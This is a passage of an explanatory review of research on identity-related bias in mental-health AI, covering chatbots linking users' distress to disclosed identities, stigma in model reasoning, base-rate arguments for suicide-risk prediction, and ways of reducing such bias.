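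*Sex and gender in digital mental health* (Cho, 2026), a review of research on gender bias, describes a study by Rickman that changed only the gendered words in 617 real long-term care records. Google's Gemma summarised the male versions in objective terms, mentioning cognitive decline and the risk of fractures, but described the same facts in the female versions as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

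Changing only the stated identity can therefore change a model's output even in real, detailed text. The output here was a summary rather than a prediction, but it could affect a prediction if a service used one model to summarize a patient's record and another to assess risk from that summary. The second model would then be given a description that makes a woman seem more anxious than a man with the same record. Care workers wrote these records, so the result is still weak evidence about posts in which people describe themselves.

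### How little of this concerns severity

Of these experiments, only the one on eating disorders changed the stated identity and scored the result on a clinical scale. It tested one model from 2023 on patients who were nearly all severely ill, and it did not cover depression or suicide risk. The others measured whether a label changed, which illness a model named, how accurately it identified the type of distress, or whether it recommended a referral.

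*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) does not fill this gap. The researchers recruited 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, and turned their answers into case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet rated the risk in each as none, low, medium or high. For suicidality and self-harm, the ratings matched the participants' own in 80% and 78% of cases.

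The descriptions include demographic details, such as one of a 30-year-old white and Latino lesbian woman with suicidal thoughts. But these details came with each participant's story, and the researchers did not swap them. If the models had rated lesbian women's risk higher, the cause might have been their orientation or the experiences they described. Vowels and colleagues report agreement by type of risk, not by group, so the study also cannot show whether the ratings were less accurate for some participants than for others.

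Older research on suicide risk adds little here. *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, a systematic review, found that only four of its 29 articles focused on assessing the degree of risk. It also notes that some studies used a single case description about a woman. Those studies cannot show how the rating would change if the patient were someone else.

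## How do chat models explain distress once a writer discloses an identity or a diagnosis?

When a chatbot replies to someone in distress, it usually gives some explanation of why they feel that way. That explanation can be wrong even if the model has classified the level of danger correctly and given the right helpline number. In one such error, called distress attribution, the reply implies that a writer's identity causes their distress when the writer has not said so.

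### One sentence added to the same post

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, measured how often this happens. They collected 654 posts from r/SuicideWatch that expressed suicidal thoughts, 153 from the same forum about loneliness or feeling unloved that did not mention suicide or death, and 500 about self-harm from another social-media dataset. They left out posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

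They then made 16 versions of each post. Nine began with a marginalised identity, such as "I'm gay" or "I'm an immigrant", and four with a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two began with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to show the effect of adding any personal detail, and one was the original post. They prompted six models to give a helpful and empathetic reply to every version, and used another model, GPT-5-nano, to check whether each reply presumed or suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of the distress.

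The disclosures hardly changed how safely the models responded. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, recognised the suicide risk in about 50% of posts, while Gemini-3.8-Flash recognised it in 96% to 98%. But within each model, the rates of recognising risk and giving crisis contacts differed by less than 2% between marginalised and majority disclosures.

The explanations did change with the identity disclosed. On the suicidal posts, Gemini attributed distress to identity in 4.6% of replies when the writer disclosed a marginalised identity and 0.5% when the writer disclosed a majority one. On the self-harm posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had almost the same rates. The difference was only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the medical model MedGemma, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity. Gemini and Qwen are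 the newest general-purpose models of the six, so the problem is not limited to outdated systems.

Some replies replaced a cause of distress that the writer had given with one tied to the writer's identity. One writer was struggling not to self-harm after surgery and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the reply mentioned the added stress of "financial worries". When the post began "I'm an immigrant", almost the same sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead, and the reply left out the worry about money. Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students write about refugee patients. The tone is kind, but the reply describes the person in terms of their group's presumed hardships.

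The rates varied widely between identities. These are averages over the six models:

| Disclosure | Attribution, suicidal posts | Attribution, loneliness posts | Attribution, self-harm posts | Identity-specific support offered, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
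| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Straight | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Immigrants were affected most, with Gemini linking their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies to suicidal posts and 34% of replies to self-harm posts. The models rarely directed immigrants to a service for immigrants, but often gave LGBTQ+ writers a specialist contact such as the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. Muslim writers received more offers of specific support, and the models almost never linked their distress to being Muslim. An average over all nine marginalised identities hides these differences.

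Attribution was about three times as common in replies to the loneliness posts as in replies to the suicidal ones (5.8% against 1.9% across the nine identities), possibly because replies to suicidal posts focus on safety and say less about causes. If so, the problem may be greatest in ordinary conversations about low mood, which safety tests seldom cover.

### How reliable are these rates?

The automated judge was usually right when it flagged a reply. One of the researchers read 25 flagged replies and agreed with the judge on 24. The researcher also read 25 unflagged replies and found no attribution, but this sample is too small to show that the judge rarely misses one. If 11% of unflagged replies contained an attribution, a sample of 25 would still include none about 5% of the time. Attributions are so rare that if even 2% of unflagged replies contained one, the true rate would be double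 the measured rate.

The judge also found attributions where the researchers had added no identity. For Gemini, this happened in 1.7% of replies to the original suicidal posts. The model may have inferred an identity from some other detail, or the judge may have made mistakes. With a marginalised disclosure, Gemini's rate on those posts was 4.6%, about 3 percentage points above this baseline. On the self-harm posts, the baseline was close to zero.

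The position of the added sentence may also have mattered. Someone who writes "I'm an immigrant" before describing money problems usually has a reason to mention it, so a human reader might also assume a connection. But position alone cannot explain the result, because "I'm a teacher" appeared in the same place and at most 1.4% of replies attributed the writer's distress to teaching, although teaching can be stressful. A few replies misread "I'm Christian" as giving the writer's name, and the researchers excluded these from the figures for Christians on the suicidal posts.

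Each model wrote only one reply per post, so the experiment cannot show whether a false explanation persists through a conversation or disappears once the writer corrects it. The posts were in English, and the identities reflect an American context. Goel and colleagues also did not ask people how such replies made them feel. They suggest that a person who feels misunderstood may stop engaging, which would be dangerous if that person still needed help to reach a crisis service, but the study did not test this.

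### A prompt written with clinicians

Goel and colleagues repeated the test with a longer prompt they had developed with a clinician. It instructed the model to silently sort each post into one of three levels of concern. In a crisis, the reply had to express concern, briefly validate the person's distress, give emergency numbers, encourage contact with someone they trust and ask whether they were safe. The prompt limited replies to about 150 words and ruled out general advice and explanations of mental health.

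Across the six models, the rate of attributing distress to a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. The replies also became safer in other ways. All the models gave crisis contacts in at least 93% of replies, and the share of replies with any of 29 listed risks, such as stigma or inaccurate information, fell to between 1% and 5%. With the basic prompt, it had been 11% to 15% for Gemini and 48% to 61% for MedGemma.

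The prompt never mentions identity, so it probably reduced attribution by leaving little room for any explanation. That may suit an emergency, but it would be a poor way to answer someone who wants to talk about loneliness. The reduction also varied by group. On the suicidal posts, Qwen's attribution rate fell from 10.7% to 1.8% for immigrants, but only from 3.4% to 2.8% for disabled writers.

The drawback was that the models engaged less with identity in general. The prompt directs everyone in crisis to the same national lifeline, so a trans writer is presumably less likely to hear about Trans Lifeline. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and leave open how a model could keep the useful references without giving unsupported explanations.

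### Everyday questions from LGBTQIA+ writers

Another experiment from 2026 found a similar pattern in less urgent conversations. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior* used 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups from Counsel Chat, a site where therapists answer the public. ChatGPT 5.3 answered three versions of each question: the original, one stating that the writer was straight, and one stating that the writer was, for example, lesbian or transgender. The researchers ran each version three times in new chats, producing 450 replies.

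ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and for 2 of the 50 in the straight version. The researchers judged the emphasis on identity unnecessary for nine questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and none in the straight version. In one case, a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, without mentioning any difficulty connected with being gay. The reply suggested that many gay men use humour as a "social shield".

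The practical advice was mostly the same in all three versions, and ChatGPT never refused to answer. In one exception, a lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. Unlike the replies to the original question, all three replies offered the mother emotional support but no practical guidance about her daughter, though one ended by asking whether she wanted some. This suggests that ChatGPT can attend to the writer instead of answering the question, but a single case could be chance.

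The researchers counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three replies to a question. They counted unnecessary emphasis on identity for nine questions, so it occurred in 9 to 27 of the 150 replies, or 6% to 18%. Even 6% is higher than the 0.9% to 3.5% attribution rates for LGBTQ+ writers on the suicidal posts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a reply can dwell on an identity without calling it a cause of distress. But the difference is at least consistent with Goel and colleagues' higher rates on less urgent posts.

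### Why empathy scores can miss the problem

Earlier research looked for differences in how empathetic the replies were. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer Reddit posts about mental health and separately infer each writer's race. They scored the replies with classifiers trained to recognise empathy. Replies to writers GPT-4 labelled Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to writers it labelled white or whose race it could not infer. Replies to writers it labelled Asian scored 5% to 17% lower.

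To test whether race itself caused the gap, Gabriel and colleagues added a race, gender and age to 11 posts from which GPT-4 could not infer the writer's race, gender or age. The level of empathy in GPT-4's replies then varied little between groups, and less than it did in replies from paid crowdworkers to the same posts. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the posts' other content.

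Gabriel and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-4 to use the writer's race, gender and age. With this prompt, the differences between racial groups were no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the gap closed, because GPT-4 judged only 47 of the posts to be by white writers. The same approach had mixed results in two other models.

Instructing a model to use a writer's race could also lead it to attribute distress to race more often without lowering its empathy score. The scoring method rates a reply as more empathetic if it communicates an understanding of the person's experiences. Goel and colleagues point out that a reply can do this by blaming a writer's loneliness on expectations placed on Black people, even if the writer never mentioned those expectations. Part of an apparent improvement in empathy towards marginalised users could therefore come from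 unsupported assumptions.

*TrustMH-Bench* also does not assess whether a reply gives the writer's own reasons for their distress, so a model could score well on all four of its criteria and still make the error that Goel and colleagues found. GPT-4.1 rated replies from 0 to 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness, while the researchers varied the stated identity of the person seeking support. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups ranged from 0.06 points for GPT-5.1 to 0.289 for PsycoLLM, a model specialised for mental health. *TrustMH-Bench* describes the larger differences as significant fairness issues, but 0.289 is less than 6% of the scale, and some difference between the highest and lowest of many groups will arise by chance.

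### When the text describes a mental illness

A diagnosis can lead to other assumptions, such as that the person is dangerous or unreliable. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models for these assumptions using questions from a long-running US survey of public attitudes. They gave each model a short description of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked questions such as how willing it would be to work closely with that person.

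The models, including GPT-4o, showed significant stigma, especially towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Larger models did not consistently do better. In *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Moore said that bigger and newer models showed as much stigma as older ones. These findings apply to the models available in 2025, which are now well behind the best.

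*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to the reasoning behind the answers. The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, added descriptions of bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis, and asked eight models to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 then searched the reasoning for stigmatising statements, using categories that clinical psychologists had drawn up.

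The reasoning contained much more stigma than the answers. In one example, a model answered that it would probably be willing to have a woman with depression marry into the family because her condition was treatable. The answer is accepting, but the reasoning implies that an untreatable condition would justify rejecting her. The more advanced Claude models gave less stigmatising answers than the others, but their reasoning did not show the same improvement.

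Telling a model to act as an expert therapist, as many mental-health apps do, generally improved its answers but made its reasoning worse. Models in this role sometimes interpreted religious practices as possible psychiatric symptoms, which they did not do without the role. They also tended to treat everyday troubles as signs of illness when given a description of someone who is sometimes worried or sleeps badly but gets on well with other people. The therapist role can therefore produce the same kind of error as an identity disclosure, in which the model explains ordinary feelings with a cause that the text does not support.

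Some of what Sankar and colleagues counted as stigma looks more like correct recognition of illness. They wrote one description to represent an eating disorder, in which a man weighs himself most mornings and fears losing control if he eats one "cheat meal". They classed a model's statement that he "shows signs of an eating disorder" as moderately stigmatising because it ignored the wellness culture that might make his behaviour normal. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder were among the conditions with the most stigma labels, and most of these labels were of this kind. Training a model to avoid such statements might also make it worse at detecting illness.

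Another weakness is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the reasoning of all eight models, including its own. It gave its own reasoning about everyday troubles only 18 labels, compared with 40 to 58 for the other models in the main comparison. Its labels closely matched clinicians' on 100 examples, but that overall agreement does not show whether it missed more problems in its own reasoning than in other models'.

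Race and gender did not noticeably affect the results in either experiment. But the prompts in both described a third person's symptoms without naming a diagnosis. The results therefore show models' assumptions about people with mental illness, and a model may reply differently to someone who writes "I have schizophrenia".

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Carik and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their advice when a user says they are autistic. They built decisions around 12 common stereotypes of autistic people. Before using a scenario, they checked that the models' recommendations changed when the user stated the stereotyped trait instead of its opposite. For example, a model might advise a user who dislikes company to decline a party invitation and a sociable user to accept it. If saying "I'm autistic" also moves the advice towards declining,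 the model is acting as if the user had said they disliked company. Goel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stereotypes can shape the advice autistic users receive. However, the study covers practical decisions and does not measure whether a model attributes a person's distress to their diagnosis.

### Acknowledging, asking and asserting

Goel and colleagues object to replies that attribute a writer's distress to minority stress when nothing in the post supports it, because a pattern in a group does not show why one member of it is unhappy. They point to clinical guidance that recommends asking patients for their own explanation of their difficulties. They accept that an unsupported explanation may still be true, that minority stress is a real cause of distress, and that a therapist who ignored a patient's experience of racism or fear of deportation would be giving poor care.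 They also accept that some people may not have connected minority stress with how they feel, and that a reply that names it could help them feel understood.

They therefore distinguish between acknowledging an identity, asking whether it is relevant and asserting that it is a cause. For the writer worried about rent, a model could acknowledge that they are an immigrant without treating that as a reason for their distress. It could ask whether their immigration status was adding to their worries. Or it could name immigration status as a source of stress, as it did in the experiment.

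Asking writers whether their identity is part of the problem works even if the model's guess is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that immigration status is a serious worry for 40 of 100 immigrants who write about rent. A model that tells all 100 they are seriously worried about their status is wrong about 60 of them, while a model that asks gives each person the chance to answer. But answering requires another message, and a person in crisis may not send one.

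It is not always clear whether a reply is asking about a cause or asserting one. In the Counsel Chat experiment, a lesbian woman wrote about loneliness and a recent stay in hospital. ChatGPT replied that nothing about her identity was a problem, and that feeling misunderstood because of it "can add to the loneliness". She could disagree, but the reply still introduces a cause she had not mentioned. Goel and colleagues' judge looked for replies that "suggest" a cause as well as those that presume one, so the attribution rates may include some cautious remarks like this one.

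## Is a writer's identity ever legitimate evidence of risk?

Suppose two people post the same sentences about bad sleep and hopelessness, and one of them belongs to a group in which depression is three times as common. Under many of the tests described above, a classifier would be biased if it gave that person a higher probability of depression. A statistician could reply that the higher probability is correct. The strength of that reply depends on what the classifier is supposed to estimate.

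### The argument from base rates

Take a post whose wording has a likelihood ratio of 10, so that reading it multiplies the odds of illness by ten:

| Base rate in the writer's group | Odds before reading | Odds after reading | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 30 to 17 | 64% |

A classifier that ignores the group must give both writers the same estimate. If the groups are equally large, the combined base rate is 10% and the estimate is 53%. That is too high for one group and too low for the other, so the classifier is miscalibrated in both.

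This can mean that fewer ill people get help. If there were 100 such posts from each group and a counsellor could answer only 100 of the 200, choosing at random would reach about 49 ill people, while answering only the group with the higher rate of illness would reach 64. But that policy would miss all 34 ill people in the other group. It would also prioritise 36 well people in one group and none of the 66 in the other, an example of how calibration can conflict with equal error rates.

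The calculation holds only if the wording is equally strong evidence in both groups. Rai and colleagues' Facebook study gives reason to doubt this, since frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among white users but not among Black users.

Identity also matters most when the text provides little evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 200, the two probabilities are 91% and 97%, so group membership makes little difference. With a ratio of 2, they are 10% and 26%, so at a threshold of 20%, group membership alone determines who gets flagged. Critics of base rates object most strongly to cases like this, where a group average is used in place of knowledge about the person.

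### Present severity and future risk

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether someone has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether they will develop it. For suicide, current symptoms can be a poor guide to what happens later. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation on the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. A forecast therefore needs other facts, such as a past attempt or a recent hospital stay, and group membership might be one of them.

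A severity rating has a narrower job, since the PHQ-9 asks only about symptoms over the past two weeks.

Posts seldom cover all nine items, but a model can mark unreported symptoms as unknown. A defender of base rates could argue for guessing them instead, and for guessing slightly higher for a group with a higher average. The real differences would justify only a tiny adjustment for race. In the US survey data that Keough used, the standard deviation among Black adults and among white adults was about 4 points on the PHQ-8, and the gap between the two groups' averages was less than a tenth of that. The gap between low-income and high-income adults was larger, at 2 points.

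### Two trans teenagers

The text may already mention the hardship behind a group's higher rate of depression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of teenagers whose families have rejected them are depressed, compared with 5% of all others, and that both rates are the same for trans teenagers as for other teenagers. If families have rejected a third of trans teenagers and almost no other teenagers, 15% of trans teenagers and about 5% of the rest are depressed, and rejection accounts for the whole gap.

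One trans teenager writes that their parents have thrown them out. The right probability is 35%, as it would be for anyone in that situation. A classifier trained mainly on other teenagers will give rejection a likelihood ratio of about 10, because rejection raises the rate among those teenagers from 5% to 35%. If the classifier also starts from the trans base rate of 15%, its estimate will be 64%. This counts the rejection twice, once in the post and once in the group average. Among trans teenagers, the correct likelihood ratio for rejection is only about 3.

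A model could learn this from data on enough trans teenagers if the data included both facts. Double counting is more likely when a developer adds a group rate to a finished classifier, or when a language model bases its prediction on general knowledge about minority stress.

Another trans teenager mentions being trans but writes only about school exams, in a post with a likelihood ratio of 2. The case for using the base rate is stronger here because the post does not mention the hardship. If the lack of any mention of family is uninformative, the right estimate is 26%, compared with 10% for a classmate who writes the same words.

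But 26% averages two very different situations. The probability is 52% for a teenager whose family has rejected them and 10% for one whose family has not. Asking how things are at home would separate the two, which the group label cannot do. The label also doesn't explain this teenager's distress, which may well be about exams.

### Veterans, with over 200 factors taken into account

Yin, Workman and colleagues (2024), in *Sexual and Gender Minority Status and Suicide Mortality*, examined how much identity adds to a very detailed record. They used data on 8.8 million US veterans who visited a VA clinic between 2010 and 2017. A program searched the clinic notes and marked 200,834 veterans as LGBT and 437,689 as not LGBT. It could not determine the status of the remaining 93%.

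By the end of 2018, 0.29% of the LGBT veterans had died by suicide, compared with 0.27% of the non-LGBT veterans and 0.25% of those whose status was unknown. The LGBT group also had a lower overall death rate, so suicide made up a larger share of its deaths, at 2.2% compared with 1.8% and 1.1% in the other two groups.

Yin and colleagues then matched the 21,942 veterans who had died by suicide with an equal number who had not, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. Its 203 predictors included diagnoses, prescriptions, homelessness, access to firearms and earlier suicidal behaviour. To isolate the effect of LGBT status, the researchers changed it in the data and recorded how much the predicted risk changed. Compared with an unknown status, a record of being LGBT lowered the study's impact score by 0.462 and a record of not being LGBT lowered it by 0.459, which is practically the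 same. Having either answer in the notes was associated with lower risk, perhaps because veterans who discuss such matters with clinicians are more engaged in their care.

LGBT veterans may still face above-average risk despite this result. Stigma could lead to suicide through depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, which are all among the 203 predictors. Adjusting for these predictors removes any effect that stigma has through them. In the example of the teenagers, adjusting for family rejection would remove the effect of being trans, even though the rate among trans teenagers is three times as high.

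The study supports only the conclusion that the label adds almost nothing once a forecaster knows about someone's illnesses, losses and past attempts. A system that reads a 40-word post has almost none of this information, so the label could still improve its forecast by serving as a proxy for the missing facts. Yin and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

The difference may have disappeared partly for reasons other than adjustment. LGBT veterans made up 2.6% of the suicides in the matched sample and 2.9% of the comparison group, so there was no excess even before adjustment. Each comparison veteran had to have visited a clinic in the year their match died, which probably gave clinicians more chances to record that they were LGBT. About one in seven of the LGBT labels was wrong, and the sample was mostly older men.

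Even the unadjusted suicide rate among LGBT veterans is either about the same as the rate for all veterans or about twice as high, depending on when counting starts. Yin and colleagues found 39.1 suicides per 100,000 LGBT veterans a year when they counted from each veteran's first visit in the study period, and 76.6 when they counted from the first note of LGBT status. An earlier study they cite reported a rate of 37.7 for all veterans.

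### Can a language model supply the base rates?

Someone who accepts the base-rate argument still needs accurate rates. Keough's simulated patients are a favourable test of whether language models have them, because the prompt asked for answers that matched population statistics. These are the differences in average PHQ-8 score across the four models' 28,800 sets of answers, with the racial comparisons limited to cisgender personas:

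| Comparison | US survey data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus white | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus white | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The models more than doubled the gap between income groups but did not reproduce the Black–white and Hispanic–white gaps, so no single correction would fix both errors. Two models scored Black personas about 0.2 points above white ones, and the other two scored them 0.4 and 0.6 points below. The gap between transgender and cisgender personas ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash, so at least one of these two models must be far from the true gap.

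The inflated scores described earlier also distort the base rate. Among cisgender personas, 18% reached the usual threshold for depression, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. With a likelihood ratio of 10, starting from 18% instead of 7.5% raises the final estimate from 45% to 69%. Part of the gap between the personas and the survey may arise because interviewers asked the survey questions, and people may admit to fewer symptoms when speaking to someone. Such underreporting affects differences between groups less, as long as it lowers every group's answers by a similar amount.

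A stronger model might reproduce the statistics more accurately or look them up, but for some groups few are available. In 2022, the US National Health Interview Survey gave 27,651 adults the PHQ-8 and also asked experimental questions about gender identity. No released file contains both sets of answers, and the survey dropped the gender-identity questions in 2025.

Suicide rates within a group also change over time. Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee (2023), in *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use*, note that US suicide rates had recently fallen among white people and risen among Black and Hispanic people. A model trained on the older figures would underestimate the risk in the groups where it was rising.

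### Forecasts that already use race or sex

Health systems have tested identity as a predictor with real outcomes, though mostly in medical records instead of posts. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) describes a study by Yates Coley and colleagues of nearly 14 million mental-health visits in seven US health systems. They built two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit. Both models could use race and ethnicity, along with diagnoses, prescriptions, past attempts and PHQ-9 answers. Their accuracy still differed widely between groups:

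| Patients | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| White | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Black | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.599 | 0.642 |

The gaps look larger when a model flags only the visits above a risk threshold. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), the 5% of visits that one model rated riskiest included nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The figures for the smaller groups are uncertain because only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide.

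Adding race to a model cannot by itself close such gaps. A race variable can raise or lower a whole group's scores, but the model needs informative records to distinguish members at higher risk from those at lower risk. Coley and colleagues suggest that people who face barriers to care leave fewer records, that clinicians underdiagnose some groups, and that officials may record some suicides as accidents.

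Models that predict suicide attempts have done better. Kaiser Permanente Washington audited the one it uses and found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports similar results from northern California, where the average AUC was 0.85 and varied little between groups. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of visits not followed by an attempt, the model caught 28% of attempts among American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 48% among Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The model missed the largest share of attempts among American Indian or Alaska Native patients, who also had the highest attempt rate.

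Some evidence from cancer research favours including race, with caveats. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, adding race and ethnicity to a model reduced the differences in AUC between groups but did not improve overall AUC. For Black patients, whose AUC had been the highest of any group, it fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Part of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from worse predictions for a minority group.

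The VA's REACH VET programme shows how choosing predictors for overall accuracy can fail a small group. Since 2017, it has searched health records each month for the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide, so that staff can offer them support. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by The Fuller Project, found that the model gave weight to being a white man and to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male". The model gave no such weight to any group of women, and it left out LGBTQ+ status and military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA.

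The VA's head of suicide prevention told The Fuller Project that sexual trauma was not among the strongest predictors. That may be true of veterans as a whole and still be a poor reason to exclude sexual trauma from a model. In Yin and colleagues' data, 97% of the veterans who died by suicide were men, so a factor that mainly affects women can hardly improve a model's overall performance, even if it predicts women's risk very well.

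The VA began using a new version in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version drops race and ethnicity and adds sexual trauma and partner violence, so it uses more information about what has happened to people and less about which group they belong to. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new model's performance as equitable across demographic groups. But the number of predictors also rose from 61 to 650, so it is impossible to say how much dropping race contributed to that result.

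### Data that people have reason to withhold

Comparing a classifier's errors for gay and straight writers requires knowing the writers' sexual orientation, which auditors rarely do. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) give several reasons in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*. Data collectors may not think to ask, privacy law may forbid it, and an honest answer may put someone in danger. Sexual orientation and gender identity can also change over time or not fit fixed categories. A classifier may therefore work worse for queer people without anyone being able to measure the problem.

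Systems meant to protect people can expose their identity along with their distress. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, investigated Gaggle, software that scans the school accounts of about six million US students for signs of self-harm or violence. In records from one Washington state district, they found at least six students whom the alerts had potentially outed to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The school board later stopped using the software. For some teenagers, being outed could cause rejection that raises their risk. These cases do not show that identity terms triggered the alerts.

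Relying on users who volunteer their identity protects privacy better but can mislead an auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 depressed gay users tell an auditor their orientation. If the classifier detects depression in 80% of these relatively open users and 50% of the other 700, the auditor will measure a true positive rate of 80%, although the rate for all 1,000 is 59%.

Inferring identity from text avoids the need to ask, but it takes away the person's choice of whether to disclose. Tomasev and colleagues warn that programs that identify queer patients from clinical notes can out people who never explicitly told their clinicians. Yin and colleagues used a similar program to study LGBT suicide, so research meant to help a group can create the same risk.

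Small groups are hard to audit even when records include identity. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models detected none of the suicide attempts among Black patients. But one test set contained only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another contained 12.

### What follows for each task

For detection, a group's base rate can justify assigning its members a higher probability, but only if researchers have measured that rate among the people who use the system and checked that the text evidence works equally well in each group. Proxy labels from support forums allow neither the measurement nor the check, so a detector trained on them should give no weight to the identity term itself.

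The case against using a writer's identity is clearest for severity ratings. Two posts that describe the same symptoms over the same two weeks should get the same rating, regardless of who wrote them.

The case for using identity as evidence is strongest in forecasting future risk, particularly when a system has little other information about a person. Even then, developers should first try to include the experiences that put people at risk, such as violence, rejection or homelessness. If adding identity still improves predictions, they need to check that it does so within the group concerned as well as on average. They also need to consider what a flag will lead to. Veterans flagged by REACH VET are offered support, which they can decline, but a student can't undo an alert that outs them to their parents.

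A response can take identity into account without using a base rate. Telling a trans writer about Trans Lifeline as well as the general crisis line requires no assumption about their risk or the cause of their distress. The teenager worried about exams may want help with revision, and a chatbot can offer that and also ask how things are at home.

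## Which interventions reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

A developer who finds that a depression classifier reacts to the word "gay" can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished system. Any of these changes can shrink a measured gap without helping anyone, because a classifier that flags every writer or none satisfies equalized odds. A useful remedy has to reduce the bias while leaving the classifier able to detect real illness and respond to distress that does involve the writer's identity, such as distress about being bullied for it.

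### Adding the missing examples

The oldest remedy was developed for the toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score. Its training data had too few harmless comments containing words like "gay". Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic, until comments with each term were no more likely to be toxic than comments in general. This reduced the bias with little loss of overall accuracy, though some differences between terms remained.

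The same calculation applies to depression. In the earlier invented example, an identity term appears in 300 of 10,000 support-forum posts and 60 of 10,000 general posts. Adding 240 general posts that contain the term would reduce its likelihood ratio from 5 to about 1.

Those 240 posts are hard to find because the text alone can't confirm the label. An encyclopedia article is clearly not abusive, but a cheerful post about films may come from someone who is depressed, so the label needs support from something like a low PHQ-9 score. The posts also have to resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. If all the added examples were formal prose, a neural network could learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose and still treat "I'm gay" as a symptom.

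### Swapping and neutralising gendered words

Developers can also edit the texts they already have. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah, in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, compared two ways of doing this on hospital notes. They trained classifiers to recognise depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders, using four kinds of word representation. For one set of classifiers they neutralised the training notes, changing "he" and "she" to "patient". For another they kept the original notes and added a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. They then gave every classifier pairs of test notes that differed only in gendered words and counted how often the prediction changed:

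| Word representation | Depression: original | Depression: neutralised | Depression: swapped copies added | Alcohol abuse: original | Alcohol abuse: neutralised | Alcohol abuse: swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (news) | 4% | 25% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
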